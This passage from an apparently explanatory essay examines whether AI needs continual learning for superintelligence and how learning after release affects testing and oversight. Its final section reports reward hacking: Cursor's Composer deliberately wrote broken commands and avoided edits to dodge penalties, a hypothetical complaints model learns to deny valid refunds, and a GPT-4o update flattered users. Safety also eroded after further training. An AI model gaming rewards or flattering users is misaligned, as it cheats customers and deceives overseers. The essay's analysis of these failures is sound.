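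Founding an institution, such as a central bank for a new currency, is a similar case. If a task happens only once and nothing in training resembles it closely enough, a system has to learn what it needs during the task, from very little evidence. If the task takes years, the system also has to retain what it learns for that long.

Generals fight few wars, so they depend on history, exercises and good judgement, and a model could learn much of this before release. To be superhuman, a system only has to use its one attempt at a war better than people use theirs. This requires sample efficiency, which a model with fixed weights could have if it learned well enough in context. In a six-day war, a commander hardly has time to improve, and a context window could hold much of what happened. A six-year war is harder, because both sides keep changing their weapons and tactics, and a system would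 need to remember lessons from many campaigns. Military staffs already write down such lessons, which a model could read, although commanders presumably also develop a feel for their opponents that doesn't get into the reports.

Amodei's remaining doubts are about tasks whose results are hard to verify. His examples on the Dwarkesh Podcast were planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel and making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. A developer that can't tell good plans for a Mars mission from bad ones can't easily train a model to write good ones. Continual learning might not help much either, because the model may not get clear feedback on its plan until the spacecraft reaches Mars.

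### Concepts that build on each other

A more direct argument for changing the weights is that major discoveries use concepts that earlier discoveries introduced. A model can use a concept fluently only if training has put it into the weights, and a frozen model's weights contain only the concepts in its training data. Such a model could therefore go a little way beyond what people knew when its training ended, but the further it went, the more it would depend on concepts that it could only look up.

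The premise about fluency is the controversial one. In the comments on his post, Byrnes defends it with a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on data from which it has removed every trace of linear algebra, the study of matrices, and then puts textbooks on the subject into the model's context. The concepts in these books depend heavily on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix $A$, for example, is a vector $v$ that the matrix only stretches or shrinks:

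$$Av = \lambda v$$

This means nothing to a reader who doesn't know how to multiply a vector by a matrix. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that the textbooks don't answer directly, and so couldn't extend the subject. A student could do both, but only after weeks or months in which her brain changed. Even if she could send her finished notes back to herself at the start, he adds, she would still have to do most of the work again.

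Byrnes bases his prediction on how language models process text. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers in order, and within one pass no information can travel from a later layer to an earlier one. Suppose a model needs five layers to understand an unfamiliar concept, and must understand each one before starting on the next. A model with 60 layers could then follow a chain of at most twelve new concepts. If training had already put those concepts into the weights, the first few layers could recognise them.

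One commenter replies that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can write down an intermediate conclusion and read it back, and because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, its chain of reasoning can be much longer than a single pass allows. The keys and values stored in the KV cache also affect later tokens, and the commenter sees no deep difference between changing these numbers and changing the weights. Byrnes answers that whatever the model writes only adds to the textbook, which the model still reads "with fresh eyes" on each new pass. If no textbook could make eigenvectors clear to it in one pass, its own additions won't either.

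Writing is a narrow channel for a complicated thought. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the model's internal state at each token consists of thousands of numbers. But a model can write thousands of tokens and try several explanations. The commenter suggests that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can interpret quickly, and to detect when an explanation hasn't worked. He accepts that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient. But he thinks a messy and very slow process might still be enough, because most of linear algebra consists of a handful of important contributions.

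Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. It would take a full pretraining run, and because linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics and programming, removing it would also remove a lot of other material. If a small model failed, his critics could say it was too small. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. The earlier ARC experiment, in which notes hardly helped with unseen puzzles, also fits his view. But we would equally expect all of this if models could learn new concepts from text but were not very good at it yet.

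There may also be ways to get a text into the weights quickly. Another commenter mentions Doc-to-LoRA, a method the company Sakana published in February 2026. It trains a second network to produce a LoRA adapter directly from a document, so the main model doesn't need a new training run for each document. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. A third reader asks whether a much larger adapter could hold a new field of science, which still seems to be an open question.

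### Learning to learn by imitation

Byrnes's main argument in the post is that pretraining can't give a model the ability to learn continually. A developer might hope that it can if notes aren't enough, because the training data come from people, and people learn continually.

He reserves "real" continual learning for processes that permanently change a system's weights and make it more competent the longer they run. One of his examples is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It starts with random weights and plays badly. A fixed rule adjusts the weights after each step, and over a million iterations the program becomes good at a game such as Breakout.

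Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the deep Q network's next move at every stage of its learning, then freezes the transformer's weights. To continue as the deep Q network would in a new situation, the transformer would have to work out, without changing its own weights, what the other network's weights would become after millions of adjustments. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program and finding the one that does the learning. A real transformer can't, because the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to carry them out, and a developer who does that is running the learning algorithm itself rather than an imitation of it.

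The same should apply to people. Byrnes thinks that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

This argument is persuasive about copying a particular learning algorithm over millions of steps, but less so about learning in general. A frozen model only needs some way to improve from its context, and that doesn't have to reproduce what happens in Joe's brain. Byrnes cites 2022 research showing that in-context learning can imitate a small number of training steps. He expects this to fall far short of what is needed, but this is an unproven judgement about the limits of transformers.

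Some disputed evidence points the other way. A commenter cites *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, which reports that a network trained to imitate another program's learning history could then learn unfamiliar tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes suspects that the network had simply seen good play near the end of that history. He compares this to watching a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss and then beating it yourself in two, which shows only that you have learned how to beat that boss. The commenter eventually agreed with Byrnes about one of the paper's graphs, but not fully about its tests on other tasks.

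Byrnes proposes a simple test of his position. Researchers would train an imitator on a record of a teacher learning, end the record before the teacher becomes good, and then freeze the imitator. If the frozen imitator kept improving beyond anything it was shown, it would have learned something about how to learn. That would be good evidence against his position, at least for small tasks.

Another objection is that today's models also go through reinforcement learning, which can reward them for learning during a long task. Byrnes admits he was sloppy in moving between different claims, but he doesn't think reinforcement learning would enable a frozen model to imitate a continual learner, because the model would still have to imitate millions of updates. He warns against concluding that language models can't scale to superintelligence. Even if imitation never produces a continual learner,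 a frozen model might be superintelligent without learning continually.

### Quantum mechanics from the physics of 1900

Science already depends on written records. The physicists of 1900 are all dead, and later physicists learned physics from books and teachers. This is a good reason to think a shared library could carry a science forward. But those later physicists also spent years learning to understand the books, which a frozen model never does.

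Imagine several thousand experts who know all the physics of early 1900 and nothing later. Each remembers everything that happens during a working day and forgets it overnight. They share a library they can all read and add to, and technicians run any experiment they request. Could they work out quantum mechanics, as physicists did in 1925 and 1926?

The first step would be easy. In 1900 new measurements of the radiation inside a hot cavity disagreed with the accepted formula, and Max Planck found one that fitted:

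$$u(\nu,T)=\frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\cdot\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

Here $u$ is the energy of the radiation at frequency $\nu$ and temperature $T$, per unit of volume and frequency. The speed of light is $c$, and $h$ and $k$ are constants. To explain the formula, Planck assumed that energy came in lumps of size $h\nu$. In a modern version of the derivation, one averages over the allowed energies $0, h\nu, 2h\nu, \ldots$, using a weighting that Ludwig Boltzmann had introduced decades earlier:

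$$\frac{\sum_n nh\nu\,e^{-nh\nu/kT}}{\sum_n e^{-nh\nu/kT}}=\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

An expert could do this in a day and record it on one page. Planck reportedly found the formula itself in an evening. The assumption is strange, but the mathematics was all familiar in 1900.

The experts would be more resistant to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light itself comes in lumps. They believe that light is a wave, so they would find the idea absurd every morning. They could still test it, because it predicts that light knocks electrons out of a metal with a maximum energy of $h\nu - W$, where $W$ depends on the metal. Robert Millikan had confirmed this equation by 1916 while still rejecting Einstein's explanation of it. A reader can therefore use a prediction from the notes without believing the reasons for it.

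Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom also fits on a page. In the model, hydrogen's electron can have only the energies $-13.6/n^2$ electronvolts, where $n$ is a whole number. A drop from the third level to the second releases $13.6\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac19\right)\approx 1.9$ electronvolts, which matches the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The experts would recognise the pattern, because Johann Balmer had published a formula for hydrogen's visible lines in 1885.

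Bohr's rules failed for helium, and physicists spent a decade patching them. By the mid-1920s they had a mass of partial rules, many of them stated in terms of other new rules. If a textbook on these rules had 600 pages of 400 words, an expert reading 250 words a minute would need 16 hours to read it. She couldn't finish in a day, and by the next morning she would have forgotten the first half. She might manage if she could keep her memories for a month at a time. A language model could fit the whole book into a million-token window, but it might not understand the book well enough to see what was wrong with the theory.

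In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on electron orbits and described the atom with tables of numbers, one number for each pair of energy levels. His colleague Max Born recognised the tables as matrices. The order in which they are multiplied matters, so for position $x$ and momentum $p$, $xp$ does not equal $px$. An expert could read this conclusion in a single line, but would have little reason to take it seriously without having seen the orbit model fail in one case after another. If Byrnes is right about notes, the attempt would probably fail at this point.

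But there was a second route, which began in 1924 when Louis de Broglie proposed that an electron behaves like a wave of length $h/p$. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger turned this into an equation closely related to those for vibrating strings and drums, which experts of 1900 knew well. Many physicists at the time preferred Schrödinger's version because its mathematics was familiar. De Broglie's proposal takes one line to write, so the library could easily contain the crucial concept.

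Someone would still have to pick out that line and think it worth pursuing. If 5,000 experts each wrote a page every working day, the library would grow by over a million pages a year, most of them wrong or useless. Einstein saw promise in de Broglie's idea, perhaps partly because he had spent nearly twenty years thinking about light as both wave and particle. An expert whose judgement was reset to that of 1900 every morning would probably pass over it.

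So notes would probably be enough to reach Bohr's atom. To get from there to Schrödinger's equation, the experts would have to pass on good judgement as well as results. They could try to do this by listing approaches that had worked, and they have enough people to test thousands of absurd-looking ideas. This would be wasteful but doesn't seem impossible. Later physics would be harder, because quantum field theory builds on quantum mechanics, and the experts would have to relearn both before adding anything.

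### When superintelligence needs it more than a job does

A manager can tell a newcomer in one sentence which supplier will extend a deadline, but a sentence from a new science may mean nothing to a reader who hasn't first learned many other things. If a model can use concepts fluently only when they are in its weights, this would limit a model doing science much more than one doing a manager's job. The two jobs differ less in how much they involve new facts and one-off decisions, since managers deal with both all the time.

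If superintelligence means beating the best humans at any problem they give a system on the day of its release, it might require less continual learning than the job of a support agent, who has to stay competent for months while the company changes its policies. The requirement is strongest if superintelligence means staying ahead of humanity for decades and taking science far beyond what people knew when the system was trained. Even then, the experts in the thought experiment struggle mainly because their physics is stuck in 1900. If someone trained a new group on the library every year, each group would start work with the previous year's discoveries in its weights.

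## Learning pooled across copies and passed to successor models

Retraining the experts on their library every year has two counterparts in AI. Developers could merge what many copies of a model learn in different jobs, or use one model to help develop a better one. Either way, no single copy would have to learn much.

### One model in every job

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines AI workers that learn on the job as people do. Copies spread through the economy, and their developer combines what each learns, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. Patel thinks it might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

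Ten thousand copies working as lawyers for a year would together collect 10,000 years of legal experience, or 250 forty-year careers. A system that combined this with similar experience in medicine, engineering and logistics might solve a hospital's scheduling problem with a method airlines already use, and it would probably count as a collective superintelligence. But most work in ordinary jobs is routine, so it's less clear that 10,000 years of it would make the system much better than the best lawyer. Pooling also can't help with tasks that come up only once.

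Patel also assumes that each copy already learns as well as a person, which is the ability he says is missing. Pooling would multiply that ability, but whether pooling could also make up for copies that lack it depends partly on how soon extra copies stop helping.

### Diminishing returns from more copies

In his December 2025 essay, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to add less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects that the benefit will follow a power law, which one can write as

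$$E(N) = E_1 N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $E_1$ is the error rate with only one, and $\alpha$ sets how fast errors fall. Patel gives no value for $\alpha$, and nobody in this debate has measured it. If it were 0.1, going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 would provide a thousand times as much experience but only halve the error rate, since $1000^{-0.1}$ is about 0.5. Halving it again would take a billion copies. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, the first increase alone would remove 87% of the errors.

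Patel argues that the first company to develop continual learning won't leave its rivals behind. The formula supports this claim, at least for small values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a rival with a tenth as many copies would make only 26% more errors. He adds that the first version will be weak, that other companies will figure out how it works and improve on it, and that human-level learning may take another five to ten years.

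But diminishing returns are a poor objection to one model learning every job. Suppose a developer spreads a million copies over a thousand occupations, with a thousand copies in each. The error rate in each occupation is twice what it would be if all million worked there, but the model learns a thousand occupations instead of one. The faster returns diminish within a job, the more sense it makes to spread the copies out.

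An average error rate can also hide the value of rare experiences. If one deployment in 100,000 meets a certain dangerous fault in a machine, there is only about a 1% chance that any of a thousand copies will see it, but at least one of a million copies almost certainly will. Learning to handle the fault would hardly change the average error rate, but it would matter a lot to the operators of a power station. The system would still have to learn the right lesson from perhaps ten examples among a million records, which current training methods are not good at.

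### Merging what the copies have learned

Patel says the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him in conversation that agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it through "some kind of batch distillations". The agents could be specialised, each with what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core" plus the knowledge and skills for its job.

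Distillation means training one model to match another's answers, as in the self-distillation experiments described earlier. Patel's brief account doesn't specify a procedure, but a simple one might work as follows. Each agent spends a month in its job and builds up its own notes or its own adapter. The developer then collects the situations that the agents met and trains a central model to respond as they would, by minimising

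$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_i(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

$D_i$ is the set of situations that agent $i$ encountered, $\pi_i$ gives that agent's probabilities for each possible answer, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the central model's. Copies of the central model then replace the agents and start the next month with weights that contain what all the agents learned. This is the monthly retraining discussed under the definitions of continual learning, applied to experience from many jobs at once.

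The agents' lessons will sometimes conflict. Suppose one firm's database stores prices in cents and another's stores them in dollars. When `prc` is 2000, the first firm's agent correctly answers $20 and the second's correctly answers $2,000. If the question doesn't identify the firm, the central model minimises $L$ by averaging the two agents' probabilities, so it gives each answer half the time and is wrong half the time at both firms.

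Adding the firm's name to each question would fix this example. The developer could also leave such facts in each firm's notes and distil only lessons that apply everywhere, such as checking the units before adding up prices. But then a person or a model has to separate the general lessons from the local ones. When Cheng and colleagues' agent applied each lesson to every kind of bug, it did worse than an agent that never learned, so sorting the lessons badly could outweigh the benefits of pooling them.

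Adding together the changes that each agent made to its weights would take less compute than retraining, but the earlier model with two weights shows why this can fail. Starting from weights of zero, an agent that trains on task A ends at (1, 1). An agent that trains on task B changes nothing, because zero weights already give the right answer. The sum of the changes is therefore (1, 1), which gets B wrong. Training on both tasks together would have reached (0, 2), which is right for both. So the developer probably needs examples from all the jobs in one place, which also reduces forgetting.

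### Whether customers would share

Many customers would refuse to hand over these examples. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay mainly about automated research, Reed (2026) notes that AI companies would have to persuade customers to share the relevant data. He thinks firms and governments with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

Removing names and account numbers would not always solve the problem, because the lesson itself can be the secret. If a law firm's agent discovers that a rival always settles in the last week before a trial, the firm will not want that knowledge in a model the rival also uses. Pooling would also make the lesson less useful, since the rival could change its habits.

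Diminishing returns limit the damage from refusals. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, losing 90% of the copies' experience would raise errors by the same 26% as before. The greater danger is that refusals would be concentrated in particular fields. If every hospital refused, experience from accounting would not teach the model surgery, however much of it there was.

Reed suggests that an AI company could avoid needing permission by doing the work itself. It might build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, or take over one industry after another. This would be slow and extremely expensive, but the company would own the data.

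In *Continual-ARC*'s test with several users, the benefit of pooling levelled off after two users, but the test is too small to be much evidence about the economy.

### Three thousand lifetimes of computation

A developer might need far fewer copies if each learned more from its experience. In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. When he wrote it, in June 2025, he expected AI companies to be doing training runs of $10^{27}$ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives

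$$\frac{10^{27}}{3\times10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

If a model learned as well from each example as the best people do, using about as much computation as a brain, one such training run could hold over three thousand lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that the model would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Training today's models takes far more computation than he estimates for a human lifetime, yet they still lack some abilities of an ordinary experienced employee. Current models must therefore learn less from each example than people do, or need more computation to learn as much.

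The comparison is rough. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and if the true figure were a thousand times higher than the estimate, the training run would equal about three lifetimes. The estimate also leaves out the brain structure that newborns inherit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nor can computation replace experience, so a run with enough operations for three thousand surgical careers would not teach a model to perform surgery if the data contained only what surgeons have written about it.

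Greenblatt also notes that learning from few examples may require a lot of computation. If so, Patel's single AI in every job might not become superintelligent so quickly, because the developer would have to pay for that computation even if the copies had already collected the experience.

### Could frozen models invent a better learner?

Greenblatt expects AI companies to fully automate AI research before any model matches the best people at learning on the job. Models could compensate for poor sample efficiency by practising on huge numbers of artificial tasks, spending more computation when feedback is scarce, and learning a skill once and sharing it with every copy. The automated researchers could then work on improving sample efficiency.

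Kokotajlo holds a similar view. Replying to Patel in 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's date was 2032. He called this difference their only serious disagreement. He thinks that once AI can do all the coding, research will speed up so much that advances that seem due in 2032 will arrive in 2028.

In a later comment on Patel's December essay, Kokotajlo describes how AI might shorten 5 to 15 years of remaining work to between one and three, a speed-up of about five times. The models would write the code, analyse experiments and suggest which parts of a system to remove to see what each contributes, but they wouldn't need to have a brilliant idea on their own. But even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a fivefold speed-up would require that share to be at least four fifths of the total, leaving at most a fifth for everything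 else, including choosing ideas and waiting for experiments to run.

Patel finds the plan "super implausible". He writes that people have been trying to work out how general learning happens for most of a century, and that automated researchers are supposed to manage it without a child's basic ability to learn. He compares the plan to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume.

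An inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides, just as aircraft engineers don't need to be able to fly. But people get better at research by doing it. Someone who has spent a year on failed ideas usually has a better sense of what to try next, and a model that can't acquire that sense might keep producing reasonable-looking experiments that lead nowhere. This seems a better reason for doubt than the comparison with children, and it can be tested.

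Patel also points out that to replace an AI researcher like Sutskever, a model doesn't need the office skills that AI companies pay to teach it. But the companies may just want the revenue from those skills to pay for research.

### The argument that research is not enough

Reed argues that even fully automating AI research would not soon produce superintelligence in other fields. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In his view, automated researchers filling a data centre would raise their models' test scores and mistake this for progress at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

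Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs they have nothing suitable to practise on. The internet contains a vast amount of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a learner that gets ten thousand times as much out of each example needs some examples to learn from.

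He thinks simulations wouldn't supply the missing practice either, because researchers would have no reliable way to tell whether a simulation was accurate. Even in software, he reports, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on the SWE-Bench test. He also argues, in a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that customers reveal their preferences only by choosing, so data on whether they will pay for a product don't exist until it is on sale.

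Reed anticipates the objection that a new diplomat has no record of her own negotiations to study either. She learns during the first few, and if automated researchers built a system that learned faster than she does, it would need only a short time in the job. Reed asks how the researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on.

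This is the weakest part of his case. Researchers routinely compare learning algorithms on invented problems, and the ones that do best sometimes work on other problems too. For example, the rule that adjusted the deep Q network's weights worked on many different Atari games. We don't know whether an algorithm that does well on puzzles and simulated offices would also do well in a real office, but a company could find out by trying it in a few. Reed's data centre is also more isolated than any real one. The leading AI companies have enormous numbers of users, and he accepts that these companies learn a lot about coding from using their own products.

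Nor does he claim that superintelligence is impossible. He expects it to come through a long process of deploying models and collecting data, which is close to Patel's idea of one AI learning in every job. The main disagreements are about three premises:

| Question | Kokotajlo and Greenblatt | Patel | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models automate AI research without learning as people do? | Yes | Very unlikely | Perhaps, but it wouldn't be enough |
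| Would automated research soon produce a much better learner? | Yes, Kokotajlo thinks within a few years | No, progress will be gradual | Not without real problems to test it on |
| Where will models get experience of other jobs? | Artificial tasks and real work | Mostly from doing the jobs | Only from real work |

### What AI companies report

Evidence from 2026 mainly concerns the first premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but says "We are not there yet" about a system that designs its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next, with no people involved.

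Anthropic's figures mostly measure activity. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant than the amount of code written, because sceptics doubt that AI can choose what research to do next.

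Staff estimates of their own productivity deserve less weight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment, notes that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on that possibility.

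In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at customer prices.

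This doesn't mean that research is going three or four times as fast. Agent time includes failed attempts and several agents working on parts of the same problem. Each researcher is running more experiments, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also has much more computing power than in 2025. Over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

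### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of research that the companies' figures mostly leave out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

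They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a computing cluster that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas.

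The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused. In round after round, the AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again with a different approach.

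This partly supports Patel, since the agents didn't learn from their own failures. But it isn't clear that a lasting memory would have prevented this. The project took only six days, and the agents had the criticism throughout but used it badly, which is closer to the weakness Greenblatt describes.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the model and software probably don't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5. They also suggest that developers could reduce the failures by using AI reviewers' verdicts to train models, if those reviewers can reliably recognise bad research. But everything in this experiment was bad and the reviewers rejected nearly all of it, so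 nobody can tell yet whether they would recognise a good paper.

### When improvements feed on themselves

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the gains may die out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when they would instead keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

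$$G = r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. The term $c$ is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. In past data, $c$ is 6.5. The term $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from making the models one point more capable. For $G$ to exceed 1, $u$ must be more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

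Cunningham and colleagues estimate $u$ starting from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point corresponds to an average productivity gain of about 9% over a period of more than a year. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average is probably lower. But they also think the benefit of each extra point has been rising, so the current gain per point may be above the average.

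A value of 9% gives a $G$ of about 0.56, which is below the threshold. In the same model, if staff and computing power keep growing steadily, feedback of that strength eventually makes algorithms improve about $1/(1-0.56)$, or 2.3, times as fast as they would with no feedback. This is less than half of the speed-up in Kokotajlo's example, and it rests on an exaggerated estimate, but it would bring a better learner closer even without a runaway process.

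The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether progress is self-reinforcing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more computers. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

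Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, but it can't fall much further until AI improves the other step too. They think agents could be good at raising benchmark scores and much worse at major breakthroughs, including ones that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also describe how a system that was only trying to improve its scores might come across such a breakthrough, in the form of a very sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights while the model is in use.

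How likely this is depends on what kind of problem continual learning turns out to be. Much of the research consists of trying many training methods and measuring what a model learns and forgets. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments without help are well suited to that work and could speed it up despite their present weaknesses. But if continual learning needs an idea as different from current methods as Schrödinger's equation was from Bohr's orbits, the two rejected papers are a bad sign. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research of this kind.

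## What learning after release does to testing and oversight

Developers will have to decide how to test a model that keeps learning after release, whoever invents it. Today a developer tests a model before releasing it, and customers use the same weights the developer tested. If the model's weights or notes keep changing after release, customers will soon be using a version that nobody has tested.

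### What a test before release can show

Suppose a developer tries a customer-service model on 3,000 conversations, and it never gives dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But this applies to later customers only if the model still responds to the same input in the same way and their conversations resemble the ones in the test.

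Even a frozen model can receive inputs unlike those it was tested on, for example when a new kind of customer arrives. A weight update changes how the model responds, so the 3,000 test conversations become evidence about an earlier model. Notes don't change the weights, but they are added to the context, so a model with six months of notes receives inputs that no test included.

Some claims about an AI system still hold as its model learns. If the firm's software blocks refunds above $50, it will still block them whatever the model learns. A claim that the model can't do something, such as break into a computer, is less likely to hold, because learning is meant to add abilities. Whether claims about what the model tends to do, such as tell the truth, still hold depends on what the model is rewarded for after release.

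### A model rewarded for closing complaints

Suppose a retailer updates its complaints model every week and rewards it for each complaint that stays closed for seven days. Before releasing a new version, the retailer uses 200 test conversations to check that the model is polite, quotes the returns policy correctly and refuses abusive requests.

In the first few weeks, the model learns to ask for the order number immediately, which saves everyone time. Then it starts asking for a photo of the receipt, because customers who have to look for one often give up. Later it stops mentioning that customers can appeal to a manager. Everything it writes is polite and true, so every version passes. By the end of the year, more complaints close, but fewer customers with a valid complaint get their money back. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat them, since training makes it more likely to repeat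 whatever it did before a complaint closed.

It would be better to check how many valid complaints end with the right remedy. But the retailer could still miss the drift if it compared each version only with the one before. Suppose the share starts at 80% and falls by half a percentage point a week. It will be 54% after a year, yet a rule that allows a drop of up to one point per update would pass every version. The retailer would also struggle to see such a small drop. If it tests each version on $n$ different complaints, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about

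$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 200 complaints per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 4 points, eight times the weekly drop of half a point. For that drop to equal two standard errors, the retailer would need about 51,000 complaints per version. The decline is much easier to detect by comparing each version with the original, because the gap reaches 8 points after 16 weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that learn from experience, whose behaviour can drift over thousands of interactions with nothing detectably wrong at any one step.

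A fixed baseline helps only if the developer measures the right thing. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter users, reinforce their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

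OpenAI's staff had trained and reviewed that update. A faster cycle leaves less time for anyone to notice a problem. Besides its edit-suggestion tool, Cursor now updates the weights of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor tests each version before release, but Composer still learned two ways to cheat. On tasks it was likely to fail, it deliberately wrote broken commands, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions rather than make risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

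Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulations, because real users want their work done. This holds for programmers, who soon notice when an agent stops editing. But a customer who gives up on a refund may never find out that she was entitled to it.

### Safety after more training

Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion weights became easier to trick into giving harmful answers after fine-tuning on maths problems, code or sentiment classification. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting of the ability to refuse.

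*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained themselves, including some that learned by inventing coding problems and solving them. All of them became less safe. When the researchers repeated one of these methods for 200 training steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Another model, trained to operate a computer, avoided clicking on phishing websites before this self-training but not afterwards.

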